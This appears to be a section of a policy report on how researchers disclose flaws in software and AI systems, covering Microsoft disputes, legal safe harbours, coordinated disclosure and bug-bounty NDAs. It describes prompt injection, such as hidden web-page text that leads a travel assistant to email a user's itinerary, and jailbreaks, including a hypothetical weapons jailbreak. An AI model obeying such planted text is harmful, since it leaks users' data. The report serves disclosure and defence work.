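Ammar Askar, a security researcher, stopped reporting flaws privately after Microsoft refused him a bounty, and he explained why in writing. On 3 April 2023 he told Microsoft about a flaw in VS Code, its code editor, that could let an attacker run code on someone's computer. According to the timeline on Askar's blog, he asked for an update after 18 days and got a standard reply. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 24 May. Six days later it told him the flaw's severity was only moderate, so he would not receive a bounty, though he might earn points in its recognition programme.

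Microsoft explained in the letter that it pays only for flaws it rates as important or critical. Askar did not accept the rating, writing that it "dumbfounds me" and that dealing with Microsoft over VS Code had been "dreadful". He announced that he would publish any future VS Code bugs and encouraged other researchers to do the same until things improved. He also listed flaws for which Microsoft had refused other researchers a bounty, so his low expectations came partly from their experiences.

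Three years later, on 2 June 2026, Askar did what he had announced and published a working exploit for a flaw that could let an attacker steal a user's GitHub access token with one click on a link. He had warned a contact at GitHub an hour earlier. In *1-Click GitHub Token Stealing via a VSCode Bug*, he apologised to the VS Code team, who he was sure would have liked more time, but called publication "one of the few levers" he had to influence Microsoft's security staff. Microsoft had recently rated another group's VS Code report as low severity and ineligible, and after looking at it he concluded that nothing had improved.

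Microsoft's account of the case is incomplete. The Record's *Researcher publishes GitHub token-stealing exploit, blames Microsoft’s disclosure process* reports that Microsoft did not respond before publication to questions about whether it had credited Askar. In a general statement that week, the company acknowledged that "some interactions have fallen short" and said it was working to learn from them. Askar wrote in 2026 that Microsoft had marked his bug as having no security impact, but the letter he reproduced in 2023 rated the impact as moderate.

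His decision doesn't fit the worked example very well. Microsoft fixed the flaw he reported in 2023, which the example would count as a success worth 10 points, but he stopped reporting because of the rating, the lack of credit and the way Microsoft had treated his work. If other researchers feel the same, a company can lose them even when it fixes everything they report.

Publishing also got him a faster fix. Microsoft took 51 days to fix the flaw he had reported privately, but it applied a temporary fix and then a more complete one the day after he published. The two flaws were different, so the comparison is rough, but he could reasonably conclude that publishing works. During that day, users of the web version of VS Code, who had no say in the dispute, were exposed to an attack whose code was public.

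### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

For several months, a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse seemed to be a more extreme example of the same thing. On 2 April 2026 he published BlueHammer, an unpatched flaw in Microsoft's antivirus program Defender, with code to exploit it. According to Burnel's *Windows Zero-Days* (2026), he had published ten Windows exploits by mid-September, almost always within hours of Microsoft's monthly security updates.

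He presented the releases as a protest against the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles outside reports. *Восемь 0-day против Microsoft* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, summarises his accusations that MSRC had ignored his reports, not paid him, closed his reporting account and threatened to ruin his life. He also wrote that he would normally have gone through the whole process and begged the company to fix the bug.

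Microsoft gave a different account in May, saying in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that nobody had shared the details of six of these flaws with it before publication. It called such releases "never justifiable" and said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". It also promised to accept reports from anyone, regardless of past interactions.

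It is unclear how much the researcher had reported before publishing. According to *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026), he said he had first reported the flaws and the exploit code. SecurityWeek wrote that several of them had not been reported to Microsoft.

Many security professionals took Microsoft's statement as a threat. Moussouris thought the statement would make researchers distrust the company, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher*. Kevin Beaumont, another former Microsoft employee, blamed the company for the situation but did not support the releases. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise, told CyberScoop that the researcher was being "extremely petty" and that Microsoft had made matters worse. In early June, Microsoft said it had "no intention to pursue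 action" against people who find and publish vulnerabilities.

The dispute also harmed other people. Хакер reported that the security company Huntress found attackers using BlueHammer on 10 April, eight days after its release, and two of his other exploits on 16 April. Some of the victims may not have known about the dispute.

The explanation changed in September, when Nightmare Eclipse revealed his identity and said he had worked for MSRC until Microsoft dismissed him. According to Burnel's summary of his account, managers told him in September 2024 that he had put customers at risk by sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders, but he says they never gave him any details. He turned down a settlement and took the company to a labour court in Cologne, which upheld the dismissal. "It was never about the bounties," he wrote, and he described the releases as a protest against losing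 his job.

This is still mostly his own version of events, and Microsoft had not publicly responded to it when Burnel wrote. Kovacs (2026), in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*, also identifies him as a former employee of Microsoft Germany. Günter Born, a German technology blogger who had covered the releases since April, found that the details matched what he already knew. But the researcher has admitted to one important lie, his earlier claim that Microsoft had sued him, according to Хакер's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026).

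The case is therefore weak evidence that badly handled reports drive people to publish. Poor treatment of his reports may have added to his anger, but a lost job and a failed lawsuit would be reason enough for a grudge. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave used his first six releases as a cautionary example of what happens when companies make excessive legal threats or break good-faith commitments. They wrote before he revealed his identity, and Microsoft's public warning came after all six, so it can't have caused them. Moussouris, who said in June that the underlying grievance was personal, seems to have been closer to the truth.

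He has also published exploits for products from CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). None of these companies had dismissed him. If a grievance against one company can lead a reporter to publish exploits for other companies' products, the first company's conduct may also endanger the others' customers, but a single unusual case doesn't show that this is common.

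### People who keep reporting

Many people continue to report after a bad experience. Kuszmar later reported a second jailbreak, Schoene and Canca contacted AI companies again in 2026, and Moura and Heidemann's group reported their flaw to Google twice. The NTIA survey suggests that most software researchers keep using coordinated disclosure despite their complaints about it.

These people had reasons to persist that the worked example omits. Schoene and Canca study AI safety for a living and believed vulnerable people were in danger. Moura and Heidemann feared they would be complicit in an attack. Both pairs also had the support of colleagues and an institution. Someone who tests chatbots alone in the evenings may feel an equally strong duty but find it much harder to spend another month on an unpaid report.

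A refusal can also improve the next report. If a reviewer explains that steps are missing, the reporter can include them next time. DeepSeek's reasons for refusing Kuszmar's second report, for example, showed him what he would have to prove to make a similar claim again. Bug hunters rank learning among the main benefits of their work, and they can learn from a good explanation by someone who knows the product.

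In the worked example, each refusal lowers p because the reporter only learns that reports tend to fail. An explanation could raise p instead. If the reporter learned enough from it to bring p from 0.4 back to 0.5, they would report the next flaw even though the legal risk and the harm from a refusal had stayed the same. Silence can't have this effect, nor can an unexplained label such as "Not Applicable". No study appears to have measured how much AI reporters improve after an explained refusal.

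Some people should stop reporting, or at least stop sending the same kind of report. The maintainers of curl would have been glad if the people who sent them made-up vulnerabilities had given up after one refusal. But a company that ignores every report gives careful researchers as much reason to leave as careless ones. It may lose more of the careful ones, because they spend much longer on each report than someone who takes a few minutes to paste a chatbot's answer into a form.

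## Safe harbour: protection from legal action and account bans

Researchers may have reason to fear a company even before it rejects or ignores their report, because testing an AI system may break a contract and sometimes a law. Companies can reduce that fear by offering a safe harbour to people who test in good faith. How much this helps depends on its wording and on who else could take action against the researcher.

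### What legal risk does to researchers

The most detailed evidence comes from *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (2026). Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas, computer scientists at New York University and the University of Strathclyde, interviewed 36 researchers in the US and UK and eight professionals who support researchers in legal difficulty. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The study covers computer science research in general, including work on software flaws and social media platforms, so it is only indirect evidence about people who report AI failures.

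Some of the researchers had abandoned projects, avoided whole subjects or kept findings to themselves. Others stockpiled vulnerabilities, keeping the details of flaws they were afraid to disclose. Those flaws stay unfixed, and the researcher becomes a target for anyone who wants them. Three researchers had been offered "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and silence, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary of the study by disclose.io, which campaigns for safe harbour. One of them thought about moving their whole family to a better neighbourhood, but said they did not sell.

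In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that fear, worry, stress and frustration were the emotions that came up most often in the interviews. One researcher, who received legal threats over work in graduate school, couldn't eat and lost weight. Others couldn't sleep or lost their jobs, and more than one went to prison after a conviction that was later overturned. None of the people who reported AI safety failures in the cases described earlier appears to have faced anything as serious.

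Park and Thomas chose people because they had experience of legal risk. Park's recruitment notice, *Research on legal risk experiences*, also invited people who had only had to think seriously about the risk. The sample leaves out researchers who never worried about it, so the study shows what legal fear can do rather than how common it is. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports that half of the security researchers and journalists in its pilot survey had received at least one legal threat. People who had been threatened were probably keener to answer, so the true share could be lower.

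A legal threat can do much of this damage even if the company has a weak case and never sues. But one lawyer told Park and Thomas that vendors often backed down as soon as a lawyer replied on the researcher's behalf. Researchers who hired their own lawyers were overwhelmingly positive about it, while those who relied on their university's lawyers had mixed experiences, because those lawyers work for the university. Someone who tests chatbots alone in the evenings may have neither kind of lawyer, and so has the most to gain from a company's promise not to threaten legal action.

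### The contracts and laws that AI testing can break

Suppose a researcher in the United States gets a children's story app to print a mild swear word. The most obvious problem is breach of contract, because the app's terms of service probably forbid users from getting around its safeguards, and the researcher accepted those terms when opening the account. The company can close the account and could in principle sue. Park and Thomas's interviewees mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, including anti-hacking law.

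AI companies enforce their terms against researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most. It gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who had helped to show that the generator reproduced existing images. Midjourney gave no refunds, so such suspensions could soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. A ban also ends any other research that depends on the account.

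*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) points out that the terms differ between companies. A person who tests eight chatbots may therefore have to follow eight sets of rules. Some rules can also affect research unrelated to jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic's restrictions on deceptive techniques make it unclear whether psychologists may use its models in studies that mislead participants, which are common in psychology.

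It is much less clear that printing the swear word counts as hacking. In 2020, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* warned that testing a system in a way its terms forbid might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law. Courts disagreed at the time about what it meant to exceed authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the law the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database.

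*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that it is a stretch to call clever prompting "hacking", since the user doesn't steal a password or break through any code. That is convincing for an app that anyone may talk to, but less so for hidden text that makes a travel assistant email out an itinerary, especially if the itinerary belongs to someone who never agreed to the test. Companies can accuse users of hacking whether or not the claim would succeed. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence.

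Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a separate policy of not charging people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. HackerOne asked the department how this applies to AI. In January 2026, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said the wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), and the department had still not given further guidance. The policy may not cover the story app case, for example, because a swear word isn't obviously a security flaw. It also doesn't stop a company from suing, and a future administration could withdraw it without asking Congress.

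Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) may also be a problem. It forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company might argue that its filters are such a measure. The US government reviews exemptions every three years. One already covers good-faith security research, and Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Supporters wanted it to include research on other harmful output.

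Petitioners for an exemption have to show that section 1201 itself hinders lawful uses, or is likely to. Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, concluded that the researchers' problems came from the platforms' control over access, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. The Librarian of Congress adopted all her recommendations in October 2024, as recorded in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Perlmutter was right that a copyright exemption wouldn't stop a company from closing an account. Still, the decision leaves AI safety researchers without the certainty that security researchers have, and the next round is not due to finish until 2027.

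Even if neither the CFAA nor the DMCA applies, a researcher could face accusations of fraud. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes a planned test of online age checks in which participants would wear simple disguises and show various identity cards. The team had taken care to avoid unauthorised access, but found that the false information was the bigger legal problem. The paper counts misleading prompts among the deceptions that researchers use. A prosecutor would struggle to make a fraud case against someone for telling a story app that a pirate character has to swear, because wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. The case would be easier to make against a banned researcher who opens a new account under a false name.

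The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime and, like the CFAA, doesn't clearly separate research from attack. *Above the Parapets* reports that the government committed in late 2025 to revise the Act, but in mid-2026 it still described reform as something to campaign for. The commitment gives researchers no defence until Parliament changes the law. Until then, a British researcher is in a much better position with the company's written permission, because access with permission is not unauthorised.

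### The parts of a safe harbour clause

In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, which companies that use its platform can adopt. It supplements an older one for ordinary security research. Each part of HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers a different risk.

First, the company declares that good-faith AI research is authorised, because anti-hacking laws punish access without authorisation. The company then exempts the research, on a limited basis, from any term of service or usage policy that would interfere with it. Without this exemption, a researcher with permission to test the system would still be in breach of contract if the terms prohibited the testing.

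The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher for bypassing the measures that protect the AI system, which deals with its own claims under section 1201. If somebody else sues, the company will state on request that the research was done in good faith. That statement could be useful evidence, but it doesn't cover the researcher's legal fees.

These promises apply only to good-faith research, which means the researcher must be looking for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. The phrase "unintended outcome" matters for AI because it would cover the story app's swear word whether or not that counts as a security problem. Holding back a finding until the company pays, taking sensitive data, or copying the model to build a competitor may fall outside the definition.

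Small differences in these conditions can affect whether a researcher is protected. IBM's safe harbour for security research requires testers to avoid harming individuals, the public or IBM (IBM, 2025). If IBM counted damage to its reputation as harm, a researcher who published an embarrassing flaw might lose protection. Anthropic's disclosure policy for security vulnerabilities limits testers to the minimum needed to prove that a flaw exists. That is sensible for a data leak, which one example can prove, but it would be awkward for a universal jailbreak, because researchers can only show that it works widely by trying many harmful requests.

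Someone also has to decide whether the researcher met the conditions. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, which weakens the promise because a company could withdraw protection from someone it wanted to sue. HackerOne's guide for companies, *Safe Harbor*, advises the two sides to try to agree and otherwise look to common research practice. It also advises companies not to remove protection retroactively. Both rules are good, but the statement that companies adopt includes neither.

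A company cannot waive another party's rights, so the safe harbour statement covers only systems that the company owns or controls. This is a bigger limitation for AI than for most software, because many AI products run on another company's model. If a travel company adopts the statement and a researcher jailbreaks its assistant, the developer of the underlying model has made no such promise and could still ban the researcher.

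A company's safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors. The company's authorisation would make a hacking charge harder to sustain, but some output is illegal to produce no matter who permits the test. Longpre and colleagues give image and video generators as the main example. They suggest that governments may need to create a statutory safe harbour for responsible testing of that kind.

The statement contains no promise about account suspensions. The exemption from the terms of service removes the most likely reason for a ban, but an automated filter that detects a stream of forbidden requests doesn't distinguish researchers from other users.

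### The 2024 proposal and what companies have adopted

Longpre and colleagues had proposed a remedy for bans two years earlier. They reviewed the policies of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Some had safe harbours, but these were written for conventional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Most developers did not tell users how they enforced their usage policies, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process at only three.

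The proposal therefore combines a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, with a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from bans. Both would cover any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, as long as the researcher follows the company's disclosure rules. The table compares the proposal with HackerOne's 2026 statement.

| | Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | HackerOne, 2026 |
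|---|---|---|
| Legal action | No lawsuits and no threats of them | No lawsuits, and no reporting the researcher |
| Terms of service | Waived for the research | Waived for the research, on a limited basis |
| Lawsuits by others | Company makes the researcher's good faith known | The same, if the researcher asks |
| Account bans | Reasonable efforts to avoid them, an appeals process, reinstatement | No specific promise |
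| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Not stated; the guide recommends agreement |

The difference in the first row is that the researcher who lost weight had received threats, which HackerOne's wording doesn't rule out, although a company that has publicly promised not to sue can't very convincingly threaten to. HackerOne's promise not to report the researcher improves on the earlier proposal, at least for people who fear the police more than a civil court.

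After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. The word "academic" could also exclude independent researchers. Other developers seem to have moved more slowly. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief from February 2025, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still recommended that safe harbours cover both lawsuits and suspensions, and noted that developers could promise this by contract without waiting for a law.

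It is unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI statement. HackerOne (2026) names Anthropic among the organisations that use its services, but customers have to choose the AI statement separately. Figures for the older security statement suggest that adoption may be slow. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an automated hacking tool, found the older statement on only 171 of the 590 programmes that a logged-in researcher could see in May 2026, or about 29%, although HackerOne describes it as widely adopted and switches it on by default for new programmes. Some of the other programmes may have had safe harbours in their own words.

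The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, covers bans as well as lawsuits. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, when those evaluators test the models and publish their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter in 2025, and Meta declined to sign the code. The code is voluntary, and the promise seems to protect evaluators whom a developer has selected, so it may not help someone who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account.

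### Whether a broad promise would protect abusers

Developers have an understandable reason to be wary of offering safe harbour. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and a broad promise of protection might then stop the company from acting against them.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection is conditional. To rely on it, a person must have followed the disclosure rules and be able to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. Someone who collected dangerous answers and told nobody would not qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* also supports conditional protection and rejects blanket immunity.

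This reply is strong for lawsuits but weaker for account bans. A court has time to look at the evidence, and the company gives up very little, since the threat of a breach-of-contract claim is unlikely to stop someone planning an attack. But if a model is giving somebody dangerous information, the company has to decide within minutes whether to suspend their account, and a later finding of bad faith won't take the information back. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that separating researchers from abusers is the hard part of a technical safe harbour.

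The safe harbour proposal includes two ways to protect researchers' access to AI systems. In the first, universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, give them traceable access and take responsibility for any misuse. This would reassure developers, but it could shut out people with no institution, and the proposal warns that companies might choose only a few partners or leave out their critics. In the second, companies suspend accounts as usual but give researchers a fair and transparent appeal.

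Allowing appeals is a better compromise than promising never to suspend anyone. In a made-up example, filters flag 1,000 accounts in a month, and ten belong to researchers. If the company leaves every account open, it protects the ten researchers but also 990 people it has good reason to stop. If it suspends everyone and hears appeals, it might reinstate nine of the researchers and, by mistake, 1% of the others, which would let about ten abusers back in and keep 980 out. The researchers would lose some working time, so the appeal would need to be quick. Companies could shorten it further by letting people register a project before they start.

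### A promise not to sue is not a promise to reply

Adopting HackerOne's statement doesn't require a company to read reports or change its programme's scope, so a company could promise not to sue people who find jailbreaks and keep rejecting every jailbreak they send. If xAI had adopted it, Barton-Cooper would have had less reason to worry about a lawsuit, but he could still have received only an automated reply.

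A safe harbour therefore helps most with the fears that Park and Thomas recorded, and much less with the frustration of being ignored. As in the earlier worked example, it may not persuade someone whose reports have been refused several times to report again. It could do more for people who have never reported because they were afraid to, since they have no past refusals to discourage them.

A company's silence can also make its safe harbour less useful. Under HackerOne's statement, researchers are expected to contact the company before doing anything that might fall outside the definition of good faith. If the company doesn't answer, a researcher who is unsure whether a test is allowed has to drop it or take the legal risk that the safe harbour was supposed to remove.

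## Coordinated disclosure when the company does not cooperate

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a limited time to fix it, and then publishes, even if the company never answers. Software researchers and vendors arrived at this compromise after decades of argument, and most of the evidence about it comes from them. For AI flaws, the evidence is limited to a few cases, the companies' written terms, and proposals for a better system.

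### The steps, and what to do when one fails

In the case of the travel assistant that emails a user's itinerary to a stranger because of hidden text on a web page, the researcher first sends the company a private report explaining how to repeat the attack and what harm it could do. The report should also give the intended publication date. Companies and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know about publication plans to decide which reports to handle first, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms in the FLARE-AI comparison include a question about them.

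The company should acknowledge the report. If a week passes without a reply, the researcher can resend it through another channel and keep copies of both messages. The disclosure deadline should run from the first message, because otherwise a company could delay disclosure indefinitely by not answering. If the second message also goes unanswered, the researcher can take the report to a coordinator. CERT/CC is the best known, and Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty and disclosure platform for AI flaws, accepts reports about any developer's system.

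During validation, the company's staff try to reproduce the attack. If they can't, the researcher can send a recording and say how many attempts it took. If they reject the report, the researcher can ask for reasons and dispute them. A company that says a behaviour is not a vulnerability has little basis for asking anyone to keep it secret. But users may still be at risk, so it is sensible to leave the exact text of the attack out of any public account.

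If the company accepts the report, the embargo gives it time to prepare a fix. Companies often need longer than they expected, and a researcher can reasonably agree to an extension if the company shows evidence of progress. Transluce, the independent evaluator, generally waits no more than 60 days after telling a developer about a security vulnerability in a public system, and extends this only by mutual agreement when the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw.

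Once the company announces a fix, the researcher repeats the attack. If the attack still works, the researcher can allow a short extension or publish on time and explain that the fix is incomplete. Ideally, both sides publish on the same day and the company credits the researcher. If the company won't give credit, the researcher can still publish their own account, and a coordinator can name the researcher in its advisory.

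### How a deadline and a coordinator replace goodwill

Without a deadline, a company can postpone a repair with little harm to itself as long as nobody else finds the flaw. Once a researcher sets a disclosure date, the company has to expect customers, journalists and attackers to learn about the flaw then, whether or not the company is ready. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora and co-authors as evidence that disclosure makes software companies release patches much faster. Consistent with this, Google repaired its lookup service the day before Moura and Heidemann's group was due to present the flaw.

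A deadline only works if the company believes it will be kept. A lone researcher may back down after a letter from a lawyer, or to avoid losing an account or a future bounty. A coordinator has less to lose and publishes advisories routinely. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not there is a fix, although it can change the date if circumstances require. It published Kuszmar's first jailbreak 45 days after notifying OpenAI, despite the company's silence. It published the joint advisory on his second jailbreak 50 days after notifying the first developers, even though only DeepSeek had supplied a statement.

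CERT/CC can't make a company fix anything and doesn't have to accept every case. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that its involvement prevents any one company from suppressing a finding indefinitely.

Companies' own policies are less firm about dates. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish security vulnerabilities, but in its disclosure policy it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until they receive written notice from the company. If the notice never comes, a researcher who follows the policy has no date after which they may publish.

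Anthropic sets itself a clearer timetable when it reports flaws in other people's software. It aims to publish details after 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and after 45 days for others, or once a patch is out, with exceptions for compelling security reasons. Anthropic could offer the same terms to people who report flaws in its own products, at least for conventional software flaws, since it evidently considers those terms fair to others.

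Google plans to start publishing some reports automatically in early 2027. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, this applies to reports submitted to its main bounty programme from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000. Google will wait at least 30 days after the fix before publishing a report, and researchers may propose edits or remain anonymous. The plan does not help people whose reports Google refused, because a refused report earns no reward.

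### Why AI flaws fit the process badly

Coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can tell whether a flaw exists and whether the company has fixed it. With ordinary software, a researcher can usually install the old and new versions and try the attack on both. Most people use AI models over the internet, where the developer can change a model without visible sign. Longpre and colleagues note that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce after a repair, and that models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. A researcher who didn't save dated evidence may later be unable to show that the report was right.

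Variation between runs makes validation harder. Suppose the hidden text works on the travel assistant in 20% of attempts, and attempts are independent. A reviewer who tries it five times has a 33% chance of never seeing it work (0.8⁵). An attacker who puts the text in front of 20 users has a 99% chance of getting at least one itinerary (1 − 0.8²⁰). The reviewer could in good faith close the report as impossible to reproduce even though the attack is practical.

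OpenAI's safety bounty requires an attack to work at least half the time, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The post also quotes an exception for less reliable attacks with a high impact, if the researcher can prove that the result was not a fluke. The threshold filters out one-off results, but without the exception it would exclude the itinerary attack. The post argues that the threshold is far too high. That argument is convincing for attacks that someone can easily repeat, and for these the number of successes in a stated number of attempts would be a better measure than a fixed percentage.

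A partial fix is also hard to recognise. If an attack worked 20% of the time before the repair, there is an 11% chance that it would fail ten tests in a row even if nothing had been repaired. It takes 14 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the attack might still work, only less often. If it now works 2% of the time, the researcher will see 14 failures in a row about 75% of the time, while an attacker with 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A published claim that a company has "fixed" such a flaw should therefore include how often the attack worked before and after.

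Many AI flaws affect several developers at once. Gleave and colleagues found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four advanced models they tested by combining simple techniques that were already public. If a researcher reports such a jailbreak to five developers, and each has an 80% chance of fixing it by the disclosure deadline, there is only a 33% chance that all five will. If one developer misses the deadline, the researcher can publish and expose that developer's users, or wait and let that developer delay disclosure for all five.

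Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that many researchers report a flaw to only one developer, which leaves the others unaware. Developers also can't force a fix onto every copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep using the old version.

### The least leverage where the danger is greatest

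If a researcher published the itinerary attack, users could protect themselves by no longer using the assistant, but the potential victims of a jailbreak for biological weapons couldn't protect themselves that way. The company knows that a responsible researcher therefore won't publish such a jailbreak.

A made-up example shows how this affects a deadline. Suppose a company loses 4 points by repairing a flaw and otherwise cares only about the consequences of publicity. It will repair the flaw if its expected loss from publicity is more than 4 points.

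| What the researcher threatens | Chance of doing it | Cost to the company | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the itinerary attack in full | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| Publish the weapons jailbreak in full | 10% | 30 | 3 |
| Announce the weapons jailbreak without the method | 90% | 3 | 2.7 |
| Make the same announcement with an independent expert's confirmation | 90% | 6 | 5.4 |

Publishing the weapons jailbreak in full would do the company three times as much damage as publishing the itinerary attack in full, but the threat is weaker because the company doesn't believe the researcher would do it. The researcher can credibly threaten to announce the jailbreak without the method, but nobody could check that claim, so the company could dismiss it. The threat becomes strong enough only when someone the public trusts has tested the jailbreak and can confirm that it works.

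Real companies also care about preventing attacks, and some would fix the flaw without pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic pay tens of thousands of dollars for this kind of finding. The example is about companies that would otherwise ignore the report. xAI may have been one when Barton-Cooper wrote to it about chemical weapons.

Transluce sets a deadline for disclosure but limits what it publishes. It may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially for models that nobody can patch, and give the developer more detail than the public. It may also publish without advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This approach is easier for an organisation with a reputation than for someone who tests chatbots alone, because people are more likely to believe the organisation's announcement.

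A researcher can also tell a government, which has more power over a company than a blog post does. In June 2026, the US government reportedly prompted the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak. The evidence for the jailbreak seems to have been weak. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack.

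Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, but Moussouris, whom it was not paying, reached a similar one. She told The Atlantic that the White House's report, which Anthropic had given her, showed "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026). A government may therefore greatly overreact to a warning if officials have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

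### What the bounty NDAs forbid

The private biology bounties restrict disclosure more than an embargo does, because their NDAs have no published end date. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they take part, but without consent they may not reveal any jailbreak, the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or who else participates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under its NDA.

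Much of this has a good safety reason. The test questions ask for dangerous biological information, and a successful participant will have the answers. Even if the company blocked the jailbreak during a 45-day embargo, publishing those answers afterward could help an attacker, and the method might still work on another developer's model.

That reason doesn't apply to everything the NDAs cover. Suppose a participant submits a jailbreak, and the company replies that the answers were not detailed enough to count. Anthropic grades submissions by its own criteria and at its sole discretion, so the participant may have no way to dispute the decision. They also can't describe the jailbreak to an outside expert, and under OpenAI's wording even the rejection letter is confidential. In ordinary software disclosure, a researcher whose report is refused can publish it as a last resort, but participants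 in these programmes give up that option before they know how the company will respond.

The NDAs may also keep other developers from learning that their models are vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that it is unclear whether a participant may tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. For ordinary security vulnerabilities, Anthropic explicitly allows researchers to report similar flaws in other services. It is odd that this permission is clearer for a software bug than for a jailbreak that could expose several companies' models to misuse.

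Moussouris asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". People may sign for the money, since OpenAI's top reward is $50,000, or for legitimate access to a model for testing. But both are most valuable to people who expect to succeed. The NDA is a heavy burden for someone who mainly wants the company to fix a jailbreak, particularly if an earlier report went badly.

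Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs. Participants would still keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. They could also notify governments and other affected developers. These terms would preserve nearly all of the safety benefit while letting a participant say that a company had rejected a finding. A company might object that attackers could learn from even a general description where to look. That is a fair reason to review the description before publication, but not to forbid it permanently.

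### Anthropic's cyber programme and the shared severity scales

Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 shows that a developer can do without such an NDA. Researchers still have to agree the timing of publication with Anthropic, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no deadline for the company to agree. A researcher could therefore be unable to publish if Anthropic stopped answering, but would still be free to warn other affected developers.

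The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic published alongside the programme runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. It combines scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
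- How easily could an attacker find or obtain it?

If attackers gain nothing from a jailbreak, it is classed as informational and the scoring stops. Anthropic's example is a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. That would have been serious before anyone knew about the flaw, but today it scores zero because ordinary scanners find it too.

When a finding gets a low grade, a published scale lets the reporter see which score they disagree with. Anthropic can raise the final level above the calculated one but cannot lower it, which makes it harder to play down a finding after scoring it.

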